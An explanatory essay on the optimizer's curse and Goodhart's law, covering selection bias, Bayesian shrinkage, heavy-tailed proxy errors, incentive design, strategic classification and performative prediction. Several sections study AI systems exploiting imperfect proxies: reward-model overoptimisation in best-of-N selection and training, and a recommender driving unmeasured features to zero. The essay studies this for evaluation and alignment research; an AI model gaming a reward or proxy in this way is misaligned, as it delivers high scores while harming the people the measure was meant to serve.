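The winner's score is too high on average even if the errors are not normal. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the decision maker should expect disappointment. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* by comparing the winner with the option that is truly best. The winner's estimate is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its error is at least as large. Which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates, so that option's error averages zero. The winner's error must therefore average zero or more.

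Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest of the three estimates exceeds the truth by 0.85 standard errors on average. With four options the excess is 1.03 standard errors, and with ten it is 1.54. For forty equally safe chatbots, each tested on its own 500 questions with a standard error of 1.8 points, the highest score would be about 3.9 points too high. A developer who tests many variants in private and publishes only the best score inflates it in the same way, even without altering any answers.

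Real differences between the options make the curse milder, because the best option is then chosen more often and its error averages zero. If the three options differ in steps of one standard error, the decision maker picks the best 73% of the time and the average excess is 0.54 standard errors. The original paper gave the excess as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a consultant noticed a mistake in their simulation.

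The chosen estimate is also less inflated when the options share their errors. Suppose two equally good options each have an even chance of a high or a low estimate. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is high 75% of the time, so the chosen estimate is usually too high. If the errors always move together, the chosen estimate is high only half the time and is right on average. This is another reason to give all forty chatbots the same questions, since an easy set then raises every score and favours none.

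Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, points out that although the curse makes the estimate of what a choice will deliver too optimistic, the choice may still be the best available. He compares the curse to the winner's curse in auctions, where the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

That reassurance depends on the estimates being about equally noisy, and the choice gets worse if some are noisier than others. A chatbot tested with a standard error of 4 points has about a one in six chance of scoring at least 4 points above its true rate. With a standard error of 1 point, the chance is about one in 30,000. If a developer tests ten versions at each standard error, and all twenty are equally safe, the top scorer will come from the noisier group about 98% of the time. A developer who gives promising but odd versions only a quick trial will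 therefore tend to release one of them.

Retesting the winner on fresh questions removes the overstatement caused by selection, because the new errors played no part in the choice. This works only if the evaluator can observe the outcome. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines research that fits a statistical model to past data, uses it to find better decisions, and then also estimates the improvement with a model. Of the 55 relevant papers it found in the journal *Management Science*, 53 evaluated their decisions with a model.

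Bastani and colleagues simulated the placement of refugees in cities under conditions where no placement rule could beat random assignment. The standard method still reported employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22% to 75%. Using half the data to choose placements and the other half to evaluate them doesn't solve the problem, because models fitted to the two halves can share a bias that inflates the estimates for the chosen placements. The simulation does not show that the real gains are zero, and one of the teams behind the published estimates has since obtained promising preliminary results without relying on a model.

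### Shrinking the estimates

The Bayesian remedy is to move each estimate towards a typical value before comparing them. Smith and Winkler recommend starting with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before any testing, and ranking the options by their expected values given the prior and the estimates.

Suppose a developer's earlier chatbots had true safety rates that averaged 85% with a standard deviation of 3 points. Version A scores 91% on 500 questions, with a standard error of 1.6 points. Version B scores 93% on only 80 questions, with a standard error of 4 points. The formula for regression to the mean applies to each version separately:

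A: 85 + (91 − 85) × 9 / (9 + 2.56) = 89.7

B: 85 + (93 − 85) × 9 / (9 + 16) = 87.9

Version A is now ahead. If the prior is right, the winner's shrunken estimate is correct on average, however many versions the developer tested. Versions with a shrunken estimate of 89.7 have an average true rate of 89.7, and choosing one because of that estimate gives no further information about its error.

When all the scores are equally noisy and the variables are normal, shrinking changes the estimates but not their order, so the developer releases the same version with a more accurate figure. In other cases, shrinking can improve the choice a great deal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about reasoning agents, describes a property with a variance of 1 and an error that is always either +10 or −10. A candidate who scores 10.3 almost certainly has a true value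 of 0.3, because the only other possibility is 20.3, so the Bayesian estimate removes nearly all the noise.

One introduction to the subject, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, calls the solution "rather straightforward". The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on the prior. If the developer instead believes that true rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, version B comes out ahead, 91.4 to 90.8. Ben-Haim asks where, in practice, the probability distributions are supposed to come from.

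One way to get a prior is to estimate it from the candidates' scores. If the scores of forty versions have a variance of 13 and noise accounts for 4 of it, the true rates have a variance of about 9. Gelman used a more elaborate form, called hierarchical Bayes, in a 2007 paper on decision trees. A single prior for all candidates may shrink a truly exceptional one too much. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) therefore lets the amount of shrinkage vary between online experiments.

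Ben-Haim also offers a rule that doesn't need a prior. The developer sets a minimum acceptable safety rate and picks the version whose measured rate could be off by the most, relative to its uncertainty, and still meet that minimum. For a minimum of 85%, version A has the larger margin, (91 − 85)/1.6 = 3.75, compared with (93 − 85)/4 = 2 for version B. For a minimum of 90%, version B has the larger margin, 0.75 to 0.63. The choice of minimum is debatable, as the choice of prior was, and the rule doesn't estimate how safe the chosen version is likely to be.

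A more serious objection to the Bayesian remedy is that the prior must allow for the truth. Suppose one version in a thousand has a fault that makes it answer every question by telling the user to see a doctor. Doctors mark nearly all of these replies safe, so it scores 99%. A developer whose prior allows only for chatbots with ordinary errors will estimate slightly less than 99% and release the faulty version. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that any prior can account for the faults of candidates selected for looking good under that prior. Their objection seems right for very large searches, but for forty similar versions of one chatbot, even a rough prior will usually be better than taking the top score at face value.

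### Why large errors matter so much

The faulty version is an example of an extremal effect, and the harm it does depends on the size of the batch. A batch of 100 versions contains a faulty one about 10% of the time, so choosing the top scorer usually works well. With 5,000 versions, the chance of at least one being faulty rises above 99%, and the developer will almost always release a faulty version.

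More generally, the outcome of hard selection depends on how often very large errors occur, which is described by the tails of the error distribution. Height has light tails, since nobody is three times as tall as average, while wealth has heavy tails, since some people are many thousands of times richer than average. Formally, a distribution has a heavy upper tail if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

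A candidate that scores 10 could have a property of 5 and an error of 5, or a property of 0, the average, and an error of 10. If the property and the error are both normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely. If the error is instead heavy-tailed, with a probability density that falls as 1/x⁴, an error of 10 is only 16 times rarer than an error of 5, while a property of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than a property of 0. In that case, the candidate is almost certainly about average.

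*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for errors that are independent of the property. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the property's, raising the cut-off eventually brings the average property of those above it back to the average of the whole pool, even though their scores keep rising. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the property has no upper limit, the average property above the cut-off grows without limit as the cut-off rises.

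An intermediate case appears when the property has a maximum. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies a common way of improving a language model's answers, in which the model writes N answers and a second program, the reward model, picks the one it scores highest. If the errors in the reward model's scores are normally distributed, the expected quality of the chosen answer approaches the maximum as N grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average.

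The decline may come too late to observe. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from the Student-t family, in which the degrees of freedom control how heavy the tails are. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality peaked and then fell as the number of candidates rose to 512. With 30, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. Raising the correlation between score and quality made the decline later and smaller but did not prevent it. A test with a few hundred candidates therefore cannot show that selection from a million will be safe.

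### How hard is it safe to select?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, attach numbers to the difference between light and heavy tails. They write ε² for Var(ξ)/Var(G), so the correlation between score and property is 1/√(1 + ε²). With normal, independent errors, they find that the score remains informative among the selected candidates as long as the selected fraction is larger than roughly

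exp(−1 / (2ε²)).

For a correlation of 0.99, ε is about 0.14 and the fraction is about 2 in 100 billion. Among candidates that exceptional, the correlation between score and property is still about 0.7. For heavy-tailed errors, their rule of thumb is to select a fraction no smaller than ε. At a correlation of 0.99, that means selecting at least the top 14%. To select the top 1% safely, an evaluator would need a correlation of 0.99995.

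Both figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The normal formula marks a gradual weakening, with no sudden change at the threshold. The heavy-tailed rule can be much too cautious, since it comes from cases where the property has a maximum. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang also gave the property a heavy tail, though lighter than the error's, the trouble began only at about the top one in four million, while the rule predicted it at about one in 256. Still, the two thresholds for the same correlation differ by a factor of billions, so a high correlation measured across ordinary candidates is weak evidence about what happens among the top scorers.

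With some heavy-tailed errors, score and quality become negatively correlated among the selected candidates. Suppose the error's density falls as 1/x^3.5, so that errors above any large value x average about 1.67 times x. A good candidate who needs an error of 3 to reach the cut-off will, if selected, have an average error of 5 and finish 2 points above the cut-off on average. A worse candidate who needs an error of 6 will, if selected, have an average error of 10 and finish 4 points above it. The higher scorers among those selected are therefore worse on average.

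El-Mhamdi and Hoang also tried log-normal errors, another heavy-tailed type. Their numerical results suggest that the property improves, declines and then improves again as selection gets stricter, but they warn that the computations may be unreliable. Gui and colleagues' theorem covers log-normal errors and implies that any second improvement must eventually disappear.

### Benign, weak and strong cases

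When errors are normal, the property keeps improving even as its correlation with the test score goes to zero, so an evaluator need not stop selecting once the correlation fades. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) therefore classifies outcomes mainly by what happens to the property as the cut-off rises.

| Case | Correlation among those selected | Average property of those selected | Example |
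|---|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed property, light-tailed error |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum | Normal property, normal error |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed property, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Approaches its minimum | Exponential property, with larger errors for worse candidates |

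Properties with no upper limit count as having an infinite maximum. The 2024 paper used some of the same words differently, calling any negative correlation among the top candidates "strong". The newer definitions are more useful to an evaluator, who cares more about the quality of the chosen candidate than about a correlation.

The strong case, in which selection gives a worse result than a random choice, requires the error to depend on the property. If they are independent, a higher value of the property always makes it easier to clear a given cut-off, so the candidates above it cannot be worse on average than the whole pool. Heavy-tailed errors can still remove all the benefit of selection.

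With normal variables, dependence changes the amounts more than the outcome. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that, for a high cut-off m, the average property of the selected candidates is approximately

m × (Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2 Cov(G, ξ)).

For the chatbots with variances of 16 and 4, independent errors give 0.80m. If better chatbots tend to have more positive errors, with a correlation of 0.5, the figure falls to 0.71m. With a correlation of −0.5, it rises to m. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the property varies more than the error. Without that assumption the fraction can be negative, but then the score and the property are negatively correlated across the whole pool, and an ordinary validation study would reveal this before anyone used the score.

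Outside the normal case, dependence between the error and the property can do serious damage that is hard to foresee. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong example, worse candidates tend to have larger errors, and the average property of those selected falls towards zero, its minimum, as the cut-off rises. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Raising the cut-off tenfold divides the average by 100 with one tail and by 1,000 with a lighter one. A lighter tail makes very large errors rarer unless the property is extremely low, so a very high score is stronger evidence of a bad candidate.

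Even light-tailed, unbiased errors can make selection useless. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the property is normal with a variance of 1. Candidates within one standard deviation of the average receive normal errors with a variance of 4, and everyone else is measured perfectly. At a high enough cut-off, nearly everyone selected is mediocre, because only mediocre candidates have errors that can raise their scores that far. Gui and colleagues prove that if normal errors are most variable for the worst candidates, hard enough selection does worse than random choice. In one of their failing simulations, the score still ranked pairs of candidates correctly 83% of the time. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that a heavier error tail for worse candidates can by itself make the property fall without limit, even when the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the property.

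El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a case in which the dependence has a recognisable cause. A recommendation program learns a user's taste from the user's reactions, but its suggestions also change that taste. The test used to choose the program's settings underestimates how easily the taste changes. Across 100,000 random settings, the test score and the user's actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest test score gave a satisfaction of 986, while the best setting gave 56,539. The simulation is too simple to count as evidence about real recommendation systems, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge, but it shows that the highest scorer can be far worse than the best option even when the correlation is 0.8.

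### Nobody knows how heavy the tails are

The theory predicts what happens with each kind of tail, but not which kind a real proxy's error has. This is hard to find out because evaluators can observe neither the error nor the property, and studying rare errors requires enormous samples. A percentage score cannot be wrong by more than 100 points, so its error has no heavy tail in the strict sense. The practical question is whether its errors look heavy-tailed within the range that selection can reach.

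Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models. When one of them, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 short texts written by a language model, the scores looked roughly normal. Its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words and pieces of words) were ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring sequences found only modest scores. These results are consistent with light-tailed errors, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers observed scores, not errors. The results also don't show whether error and quality are dependent. Other experiments have found that quality declines under strong optimisation of a reward model, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence is the reason.

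Gui and colleagues provide better evidence because they used answers whose correctness they could check. They tested 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 answers to each question from each of four language models. In six combinations, all of which involved writing code, the answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. For three of those reward models, choosing the top scorer did worse than picking an answer at random even in the smallest pools, and by N = 32 it had lowered the share of correct programs by 8 to 17 percentage points. No independent error could cause this, however heavy its tail. The other 59 combinations showed no such failure, but they might in pools of more than 32 answers, which the study did not test.

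Some researchers have tried to adjust selection to the tail of the scores, which is observable. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate a tail for each question and select less aggressively when it is heavy. They report better results than fixed methods on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But "heavy" has a different meaning in their work, where scores have a maximum and a heavy tail means that many answers score close to it. The shape of the scores also does not show whether the top answers are right. In Gui and colleagues' data, a measure of how spread out the top scores were predicted where selection would fail no better than guessing.

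Training a model on a reward model's scores may be riskier than choosing the highest-scoring of its answers. Developers usually penalise the model during training for departing from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when the errors in the scores are heavy-tailed. A model could behave as before almost all the time and very rarely produce an answer whose score is enormously too high. Its average score could then rise without limit, with almost no penalty and no improvement in quality. Choosing the highest-scoring of n answers is less vulnerable to this problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of tails, the expected score grows no faster than a power of log n, though this doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer is any better.

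Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that there should be a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI, because nobody can locate the point of failure in advance. They also consider the strong case the plausible default, because the conditions for better outcomes are narrow. The first argument has some force, but the second goes beyond the theorems, which prove the strong case only for particular kinds of dependence. Not knowing what the tail looks like is no evidence that it is of the worst kind.

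Demski and Garrabrant describe quantilization, a way to limit the overestimate caused by selection without knowing the tail. The developer starts with a source of candidates whose average error is known to be at most a small value c, and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction f instead of taking the single best. Even if all the overestimation is in that fraction, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. If c is half a point, this limit is 5 points when choosing from the top 10% and 50 points when choosing from the top 1%. The limit holds for any tail and any dependence, but to find a trustworthy value for c, the developer still has to check a sample of ordinary candidates against the property itself.

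## What happens when effort follows the measure

Releasing the best of forty chatbots does not change any of them. But if the developer pays its engineers a bonus for every extra point on the 500-question test, the engineers change how they work, which changes the chatbots. Causal and adversarial Goodhart effects both arise when somebody acts to raise the score, because the action may bypass or damage the property the test stands for.

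### Paying for one task out of two

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", a catalogue of organisations that reward one kind of behaviour and hope for another. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but promote people for research. John, Caldwell and colleagues survey such failures across several disciplines in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2024). They retell a story about the American manufacturer Lincoln Electric, which paid typists for each key they struck. Some typists apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key over and over.

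Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled the problem mathematically in 1991. A worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. A bonus for the measured task makes the worker try harder at it, but every hour spent on the other task now costs the worker the bonus that hour could have earned.

Suppose an engineer splits the week between tidy one-message questions, which the test covers, and long conversations, which it doesn't. An extra hour on the questions is worth £30 to the company, and an extra hour on the conversations is worth £50. Write s for the time the engineer takes away from conversations for each hour that the bonus adds to the questions. In a simple version of the model, with no noise in the score, the best bonus for each extra hour's worth of score is

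£30 − s × £50.

If the engineer takes no time from conversations, the company should pay the full £30. If s is 0.5, the best bonus is £5, and if s is 0.6 or more, the company should pay no bonus. If work on the questions makes the engineer more willing to work on conversations, s is negative and the best bonus exceeds £30. If the engineer dislikes risk, noise in the score pushes the best bonus closer to zero.

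In Holmström and Milgrom's starkest case, a worker will gladly do a certain amount of work for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how it is split between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The work is worthless to the employer if the unmeasured task gets no attention. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, draws all the effort to it, so the best contract is a fixed salary. This holds even if the worker is indifferent to risk. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested redesigning jobs so that one person does the measurable tasks and another does the rest. A bonus for the first person then takes no effort away from the second person's work.

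John and colleagues attribute the prevalence of fixed wages to this problem, and note that economists have tended to take a practice's survival in real companies as evidence that it is optimal. That inference is weak here, since companies may also pay fixed wages out of custom or because measuring performance is expensive. The model is more useful as a guide to what an employer needs to know. The best bonus depends on s, which can't be determined from test scores alone.

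### What happens to the features a proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a program that optimizes only its proxy. People want more of several features of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. Every feature has a lower bound. Resources are limited, so past some point one feature can rise only if another falls.

Their first theorem is that when a program settles in a state where the proxy is as high as possible, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lower bound. If a missing feature were above its bound, the program could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources for a feature that the proxy counts. The proxy would then rise, so it could not have been at its maximum.

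Their main example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and limits on attention and screen space keep the sum of their squares to 100 or less. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder and more expensive, and well-being is extremely difficult. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose none of the four can fall below zero and the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

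| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The program may pass through the best possible state, but nothing makes it stop there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the reversal by a feature's sensitivity, which is the value gained by raising it slightly divided by the resources needed to do so. At the start, a small increase in revenue uses half as many resources as the same increase in well-being, so trading well-being for revenue adds value. Once all four features reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and each further trade loses value while the proxy keeps rising as before.

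One remedy is to make the program hold the missing features constant, because any rise in the proxy is then a rise in total value. Another is for people to revise the proxy as the program works. If the program never wastes resources and takes small steps between revisions, a proxy made up of the most sensitive features guarantees an improvement. If the program might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, because it could wreck a missing feature for a tiny gain elsewhere. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies eventually reaches the best possible state if the proxy always pairs the most sensitive feature with the least sensitive one and the program holds everything else constant.

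Neth replies in *Against Proxy Optimization* that revising the proxy in this way requires measuring every feature and its sensitivity, and that anyone who could do this would hardly need a proxy. This is a little too strong, because a company might be able to survey its community's well-being once a year but not every hour. A yearly revision would then help if the program changed the site slowly enough between surveys. It would not help with features that nobody can measure.

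### When the result is worse than the starting point

Driving a feature to its lower bound is not always harmful. In one of Neth's examples, value is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and x + y can be at most 5. Setting x to 0 and y to 5 maximises both the proxy and the value. Some further condition must therefore determine when omitting a feature from the proxy does harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition called compactness. It requires that, for any level of value, the states that reach that level within the available resources form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the features' lower bounds. Pushing the features far enough in any direction therefore leads to a state that either exceeds the available resources or falls below that level. They prove that if compactness holds, maximising the proxy eventually takes value below any given level, provided that some feature missing from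 the proxy has a low enough lower bound.

Neth tests this condition on a world with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Value is x + y, the proxy is x, neither feature can be negative, and the affordable states satisfy

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a value of 6.64. Maximising the proxy leads to y = 0 and x ≈ 4.25, for a value of 4.25. This lowers the value from 6 if the world starts at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 if the world starts at (2, 2).

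From (2, 2), the program can raise x to 4 without lowering y, because 2⁴ + 2² is exactly 20, and value is then 6. It then gives up both points of beauty to gain the last quarter of a point of happiness. An evaluator who compared only the start and the end would record a modest success and miss that stopping at x = 4 would have brought about eight times the gain.

Neth first objects that compactness is too weak to explain why proxies fail. Compactness holds in this example whatever the starting point, yet only the world that starts at (3, 3) ends up worse off. The theorem describes what would happen if beauty could fall far enough, but here it can't fall below zero.

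Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out every measure of value that has a floor. For example, changing value from x + y to 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) puts it between 0 and 1 but ranks all the states as before, so the program does the same damage. Yet compactness now fails. If the chosen level is below the floor, every feasible state reaches it, and those states extend without limit once one ignores the lower bounds. It is odd that a change of scale decides whether the condition holds, but this doesn't refute the theorem, which is about value falling without limit, and value with a floor cannot do that.

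Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every attainable state with the highest value, at least one missing feature is above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy then never produces the best state.
- **Actual Balance:** some missing feature is above its lower bound now, and every attainable state with that feature at its bound is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they were at the start.

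Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, because the best state contains plenty of beauty. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where value is 6 and no attainable state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2). The change of scale doesn't affect either condition, because both depend only on which states are better than which. Neth also measures the loss from using the proxy, which is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Finding and pursuing the true value is worthwhile if doing so sacrifices less value than that.

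Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. By the first theorem, the missing features already fall to their lower bounds, and Actual Balance adds the assumption that such a state is worse than the present one. It is still useful because it gives evaluators a question they can answer. The chatbot developer can ask whether it would prefer today's chatbot to one with a perfect test score and the worst possible handling of everything the test leaves out.

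These results describe the long run and don't show how soon the damage begins. They also assume that the features compete for resources, which is often only partly true. A website whose community collapsed would presumably lose advertisers too, so a program that pursued revenue would have a reason to stop before well-being reached zero. Neth tentatively advises stopping the maximisation of the proxy when things start to get worse, then looking for a better proxy. This requires someone to notice the decline in time and work out whether the program caused it.

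### Applicants who can see the rule

The website's community doesn't plan its response to the program, but applicants for a school place or a loan may study the rule and change what they present. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) asks how an evaluator who expects this should choose a rule. The paper begins with the finding that the number of books in a family's home correlates strongly with a child's success at school. If a school used this number in admissions, parents could fill their attics with unread books.

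In their model, a player called the Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects applicants. Another player, the Contestant, sees the rule and can change his or her features at a cost that both players know. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so the Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2 and leads to acceptance. The Jury wants its decisions to match what applicants deserved on their original features.

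Suppose a school wants to admit children from homes that already have at least 100 books. Books cost £2 each, and every family will spend up to £100 to get a place. If the school requires 100 books, families with only 50 will buy another 50 and get in. If it requires 150, a family with 100 will buy 50 more, but a family with 99 would need 51 and will give up. The school then admits exactly the families it wanted, even though for many of them the number of books on the application form is higher than the number they had originally.

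The main result covers what Hardt and colleagues call separable costs, which have the form

cost of moving from x to y = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)),

where c₂ depends only on the features an applicant ends up with and c₁ only on the original ones. With such costs, the Jury loses nothing by scoring applicants on c₂ and setting a single bar. An algorithm can try the possible bars on labelled examples and get as close as desired to the best achievable accuracy, given enough examples. It runs efficiently even when the true classification is too complicated to learn efficiently, because the applicants' changes blur the fine detail.

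Finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard for general costs, even when they behave like ordinary distances, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers local optima in this game. In experiments with spam reviews from the Brazilian social network Apontador, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier once spammers gamed even slightly, and it still did when the assumed costs were somewhat wrong.

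The assumption of separable costs is restrictive. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that, under this assumption, changing between any two sets of features is free in at least one direction. That is reasonable for books, which anyone can throw away, but a violinist who takes up chess and a chess player who takes up the violin both face years of practice.

A more serious difficulty for a school is that some families can spend more than others. If rich families will spend £200, enough for 100 books, and poor families only £40, enough for 20, a bar of 150 books admits rich families that already own at least 50 but poor families only if they already own at least 130. A single bar cannot remove this differential error.

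Correct decisions may also be expensive for the people who deserve to pass. In the original example, each family with exactly 100 books spends £100 on books that nobody reads. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) distinguishes what qualified applicants spend from the "social burden", an earlier measure based on the least they would have to spend to get in. A poor family with 120 books would need to spend £60, so it gives up and spends nothing. If the school looked only at actual spending, it would miss the harm to this family.

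Hardt and colleagues argue that the school can't rely on keeping its rule secret, because rules leak and applicants can learn about them from who gets in.

### Telling gaming from improvement

Hardt and colleagues judge applicants by their original features, so they treat every change as gaming. But if children learn from reading the new books, the school should be pleased that their parents bought them. A better rule would reward changes that improve the property and remove the incentive for the others.

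*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows when such a rule exists. Suppose a teacher can see a student's exam and homework marks but not how the student earned them. An hour of study adds 3 points to each mark, an hour of preparing to cheat adds 5 to the exam mark alone, and an hour of copying adds 5 to the homework mark alone. The student cares only about the final grade.

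Two measures that are each easy to game can work well together. For example, a student may earn the most points per hour by cheating if only the exam counts, or by copying if only the homework counts. But if the grade is the sum of the two marks, an hour of study adds 6 points and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 5, so the student studies.

Now suppose that cheating and copying each add 7 points an hour. An hour split evenly between them adds 3.5 points to each mark, while an hour of study adds 3. No rule that rewards higher marks can now make the student study, because cheating and copying raise every mark the teacher can see by more than studying does. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the general obstacle, and that without it a weighted sum of the measures is enough to bring about the intended effort.

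Real students may study because they enjoy it or are afraid of getting caught cheating, so the result is pessimistic about them. It also assumes that students understand the rule correctly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) considers people who may misunderstand the rule or which features influence which others. These people need only pass, so they put in enough effort to be reasonably confident of passing, whereas Kleinberg and Raghavan's students always try to raise their scores. A pass mark is therefore unlikely to motivate students who are already comfortably above it.

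To design such a rule, the evaluator must know what causes what. Books and school success may be correlated because children learn from the books, or because educated parents own many books and also help with homework. Rewarding book ownership produces better pupils only in the first case. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020), John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt proved that anyone with a general method for finding rules that encourage improvement could use it to solve difficult problems of causal inference.

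The school therefore cannot learn from more application forms whether owning books helps children do better. It could test this by giving books to randomly chosen families. Even if their children do better, rewarding book ownership might still fail, because parents who buy books to win a place may not encourage their children to read them.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Applicants who respond to a rule also change the data the evaluator will use to choose the next rule. Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied this feedback in *Performative Prediction* (2020), where they call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects borrowers to default may charge them more interest, which makes them more likely to default.

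Suppose the default rate in some group is 10% plus half of whatever rate the bank predicts. The bank first predicts 10% and observes 15%. It then predicts 15% and observes 17.5%, and so on until it both predicts and observes 20%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if outcomes respond weakly enough to the predictions and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. In this example, the default rate must rise by less than one point for each point added to the prediction. If it rose by 1.2 points instead, an initial prediction of 10% would lead to an observed rate of 22%, then 36.4% in the next round, and the rate would keep climbing.

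A stable prediction can still be undesirable. An auditor who checked the bank's 20% default prediction against its records would find it accurate, even though half of those defaults were caused by the interest rates the bank set based on its own predictions. Stability doesn't guarantee the greatest possible accuracy either, because a different model might lead to outcomes that are easier to predict.

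The school with a bar of 150 books has a similar problem. Every family that originally owned between 100 and 149 books now reports 150, so nobody in the school's records falls in that range. An analyst with only these records would find that a bar of 100 separates deserving from undeserving applicants just as well, and might recommend it to spare families the expense. The following year, families with 50 books would raise their count to 100 and get in.

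### What drives proxy failure and what limits it

John and colleagues argue that one mechanism underlies cases from economics, ecology and neuroscience. A regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. They call any resulting divergence between the goal and the proxy "proxy failure", so the term also covers Goodhart effects in which the property the proxy stands for continues to improve.

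A proxy is likely to be pushed towards failure when it has consequences for the agents and they can raise it in several ways, some of which bypass the goal. In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for dead rats, and later for rats' tails alone. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but people soon noticed live rats without tails, and some residents had begun to breed rats for the bounty. When the programme ended, breeders released their stock and the number of rats surged. Residents could get tails by killing rats or by farming them, and farming was apparently easier.

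Agents can exploit a measure without intending to. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, and the newborns must race to reach one. An observer in 1920 counted 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats. The race seems to select for health, but a weak newborn with unusually strong forearms can beat a healthier rival. Natural selection therefore favours strong forearms.

John and colleagues suggest that complicated systems are more prone to failure because they offer more ways to raise the proxy, though they acknowledge that nobody has tested this rigorously. Commentaries published with their article propose other causes. Moldoveanu argues that agents usually understand the task better than the regulator does and spend more time thinking about it. Watve points out that several parties may benefit from the same inflated number. A journal and its authors both gain when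 the journal's impact factor (its average number of citations per article) rises, so neither has much reason to object to tricks that raise it.

Haig suggests that explicit marking criteria are easier to game, and that people may strive harder for excellence when they don't know how others will judge their work. This conflicts with Hardt and colleagues' preference for public rules. Vague criteria probably work best for something like an art prize, where applicants get few chances to learn what the judges like. A bank that makes thousands of lending decisions reveals much more about its rule, and the people it turns down have a stronger claim to know why.

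Pressure on the regulator can limit failure. A company that rewards the wrong work loses money and must eventually change its bonuses or go bankrupt. John and colleagues contrast this with a story, probably apocryphal, about a Soviet factory that made millions of flimsy nails when planners counted nails, and a single enormous one when they weighed them. But competition constrains companies only loosely, since a profitable company can afford a bad bonus scheme for years. Profit is also a proxy. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts without customers' knowledge because the bank rewarded them for selling more products, which harmed customers before it harmed the bank.

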